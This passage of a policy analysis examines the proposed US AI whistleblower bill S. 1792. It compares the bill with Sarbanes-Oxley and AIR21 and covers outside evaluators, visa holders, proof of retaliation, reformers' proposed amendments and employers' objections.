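Some of the people who find dangers in AI models work for independent organisations, not the lab that built the model. Labs often give these organisations early access for testing, sometimes without paying them. S. 1792 binds whoever pays the worker, so a tester's own organisation couldn't punish the tester for reporting to an agency. The bill wouldn't clearly stop the lab from retaliating by cutting off access to its models.

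Finance had a comparable problem with who the law covered. Gitau and colleagues cite Senators Leahy and Grassley's complaint that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also protected employees of a public company's contractors. That rule would still be hard to apply to AI evaluators who test without a paid contract.

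For workers on visas, the timing of the procedure can be worse than the delay in pay. The 60 days an H-1B worker usually has after losing a job run out long before the 180-day wait for federal court ends. A reinstatement order also helps less if the engineer has already had to leave the country. S. 1792 bans discrimination "in any other manner", which might cover a company that withdraws a visa application in retaliation, but dismissal alone can have the same effect.

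The small number of frontier labs makes a bad reference more damaging. But in finance, when a registered broker leaves, the firm must file a form with the industry's regulator explaining why, and a future employer will read it. AI companies have no such system. Strong demand for engineers may also help a dismissed tester find work outside the frontier labs, though perhaps not in the same kind of safety testing.

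### Proving the reason for a dismissal

The timing of a dismissal proves little by itself. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this came within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She flatly denies discriminating against him.

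Both accounts fit the public timeline. The company would hold the evidence that might show which is right, such as when the colleague complained, who investigated, and how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of the same thing. The company's account would be stronger if the investigation began before she objected to the launch, and hers would be stronger if managers started looking for a complaint afterwards.

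AIR21's burdens of proof would help her considerably, but only if a statute protected her warnings. A concern about child safety doesn't necessarily meet SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold, and California's general whistleblower law would require her to reasonably believe that something illegal had happened. S. 1792's danger standard would fit her warnings better.

Like AI labs, airlines and banks dismiss people for reasons that may be genuine or invented. Safety staff at AI labs may face a particular difficulty because objecting to launches is part of their job, so almost any dismissal will come soon after an objection. A manager can also describe the same behaviour as conscientious testing or as being hard to work with.

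### Whether AI needs its own law

Like AI lab employees, bankers receive much of their pay in deferred shares, work with valuable secrets and sign confidentiality agreements. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank protect them without a special rule for unvested shares. The clearest difference is that most frontier labs' shares have no public market price. If a lab lists its shares, that difference largely disappears, and its employees gain Sarbanes-Oxley protection for reporting fraud.

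A general law might also protect warnings about danger better than an AI law. New York and Britain protect warnings about public safety in any industry, so a whistleblower doesn't have to prove that the fault involved "artificial intelligence". S. 1792 defines that term broadly but excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A company could use that exclusion to dispute whether its product counts as AI, which has nothing to do with whether it retaliated.

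The bill applies beyond AI labs, as OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also notes, so it is already fairly general. Yet its supporters justify it by citing conditions at a few companies.

The best argument for an AI-specific law is practical, since Congress usually protects whistleblowers one industry at a time. Luskin sees S. 1792 as part of that pattern. Sayidali and colleagues add that Congress passed the financial laws only after Enron and the 2008 crisis, while lawmakers already know how AI companies have discouraged reports. A general law would protect the engineer's warning about as well as S. 1792, and neither would create a regulator to receive it.

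### Proposed amendments and employers' objections

Gitau and colleagues, of the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, want Congress to pass S. 1792 with amendments. The table lists their main proposals and the difficulties each would probably raise.

| Proposed change | Effect on the invented engineer | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "failure to appropriately respond" | The first message would count if it described a serious danger | Companies that fix problems quickly would lose a defence |
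| Cover violations of state AI laws | A breach of SB 53 could support a federal complaint | Federal protection would vary with state law |
| Include shares in back pay | $1.2 million in the example, rather than $600,000 | Judges would have to value private shares |
| Presume retaliation if punishment comes within 90 days | The company would have to rebut the presumption, because it acted after 42 days | Someone expecting dismissal could make a report first |
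| Let visa holders stay and work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending | An engineer on a visa could see the case through | Some people might complain mainly to stay |
| Ban agreements that discourage disclosures | OpenAI's old exit papers could be illegal before anyone was punished | Employers would have to rewrite standard contracts |
| Protect outside evaluators | A tester from another organisation could complain about the lab | Labs would owe duties to people they don't employ |
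| Allow a court order before the case ends | The salary might resume months earlier | A judge would have to act on incomplete evidence |

The 90-day presumption comes from a California law, SB 497. It would help more at the hearing than at the start of a complaint, since OSHA would probably investigate anyway if a dismissal came six weeks after a warning. The visa proposal has weaker support in existing law than it suggests, because the POWER Act, which it cites as a direct precedent, is itself only a proposal.

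Gitau and colleagues also want the Labor Department to be able to fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A lab with revenue of $5 billion could owe $50 million for dismissing one engineer. Under AIR21, the maximum civil penalty, which the FAA administers, was $1,000 when OSHA wrote its rules. A large fine would make companies take even a poorly paid employee's complaint seriously. It could also complicate settlements, because a company would want to know that paying the employee would end the risk of a fine.

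Their draft would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison. The maximum would rise to five years if the employee had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, as many AI safety complaints would. The threat of prison might deter a manager more than a fine that the company pays. But a manager who fears prosecution can refuse to testify, and the employee may need that manager's evidence to win.

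Reformers disagree about whether to protect public disclosures. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, who also co-wrote that proposal, advise against such a rule in a separate guide from the same month because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

In *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), the law firm Fisher Phillips gives the employers' side. It warns that companies could face complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and "other subjective concerns". Companies would also have to preserve internal messages about AI and revise their contracts, reporting procedures and training. The firm suggests that industry groups may want to comment on the bill's scope, since the bill could cover every employer that uses AI tools.

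The objection about scope is persuasive, because a clinic that buys scheduling software has little in common with a lab that tests whether models can attack computers. A fine based on revenue would make that difference matter more. Congress could answer this objection by applying the toughest rules, such as the fines and the ban on restrictive contracts, only to frontier developers. The objection about subjective concerns is weaker, because the bill already requires a reasonable belief, and courts have long decided what counts as a substantial and specific danger in cases about government employees.

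Employers may win changes to a bill before it passes. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Gitau and colleagues also don't propose extending the shortest deadline in S. 1792, the 90 days for complaining to the Labor Department, though they list the bill's six-year limit on lawsuits. Ganz and Koch's guide recommends at least three years for retaliation claims.
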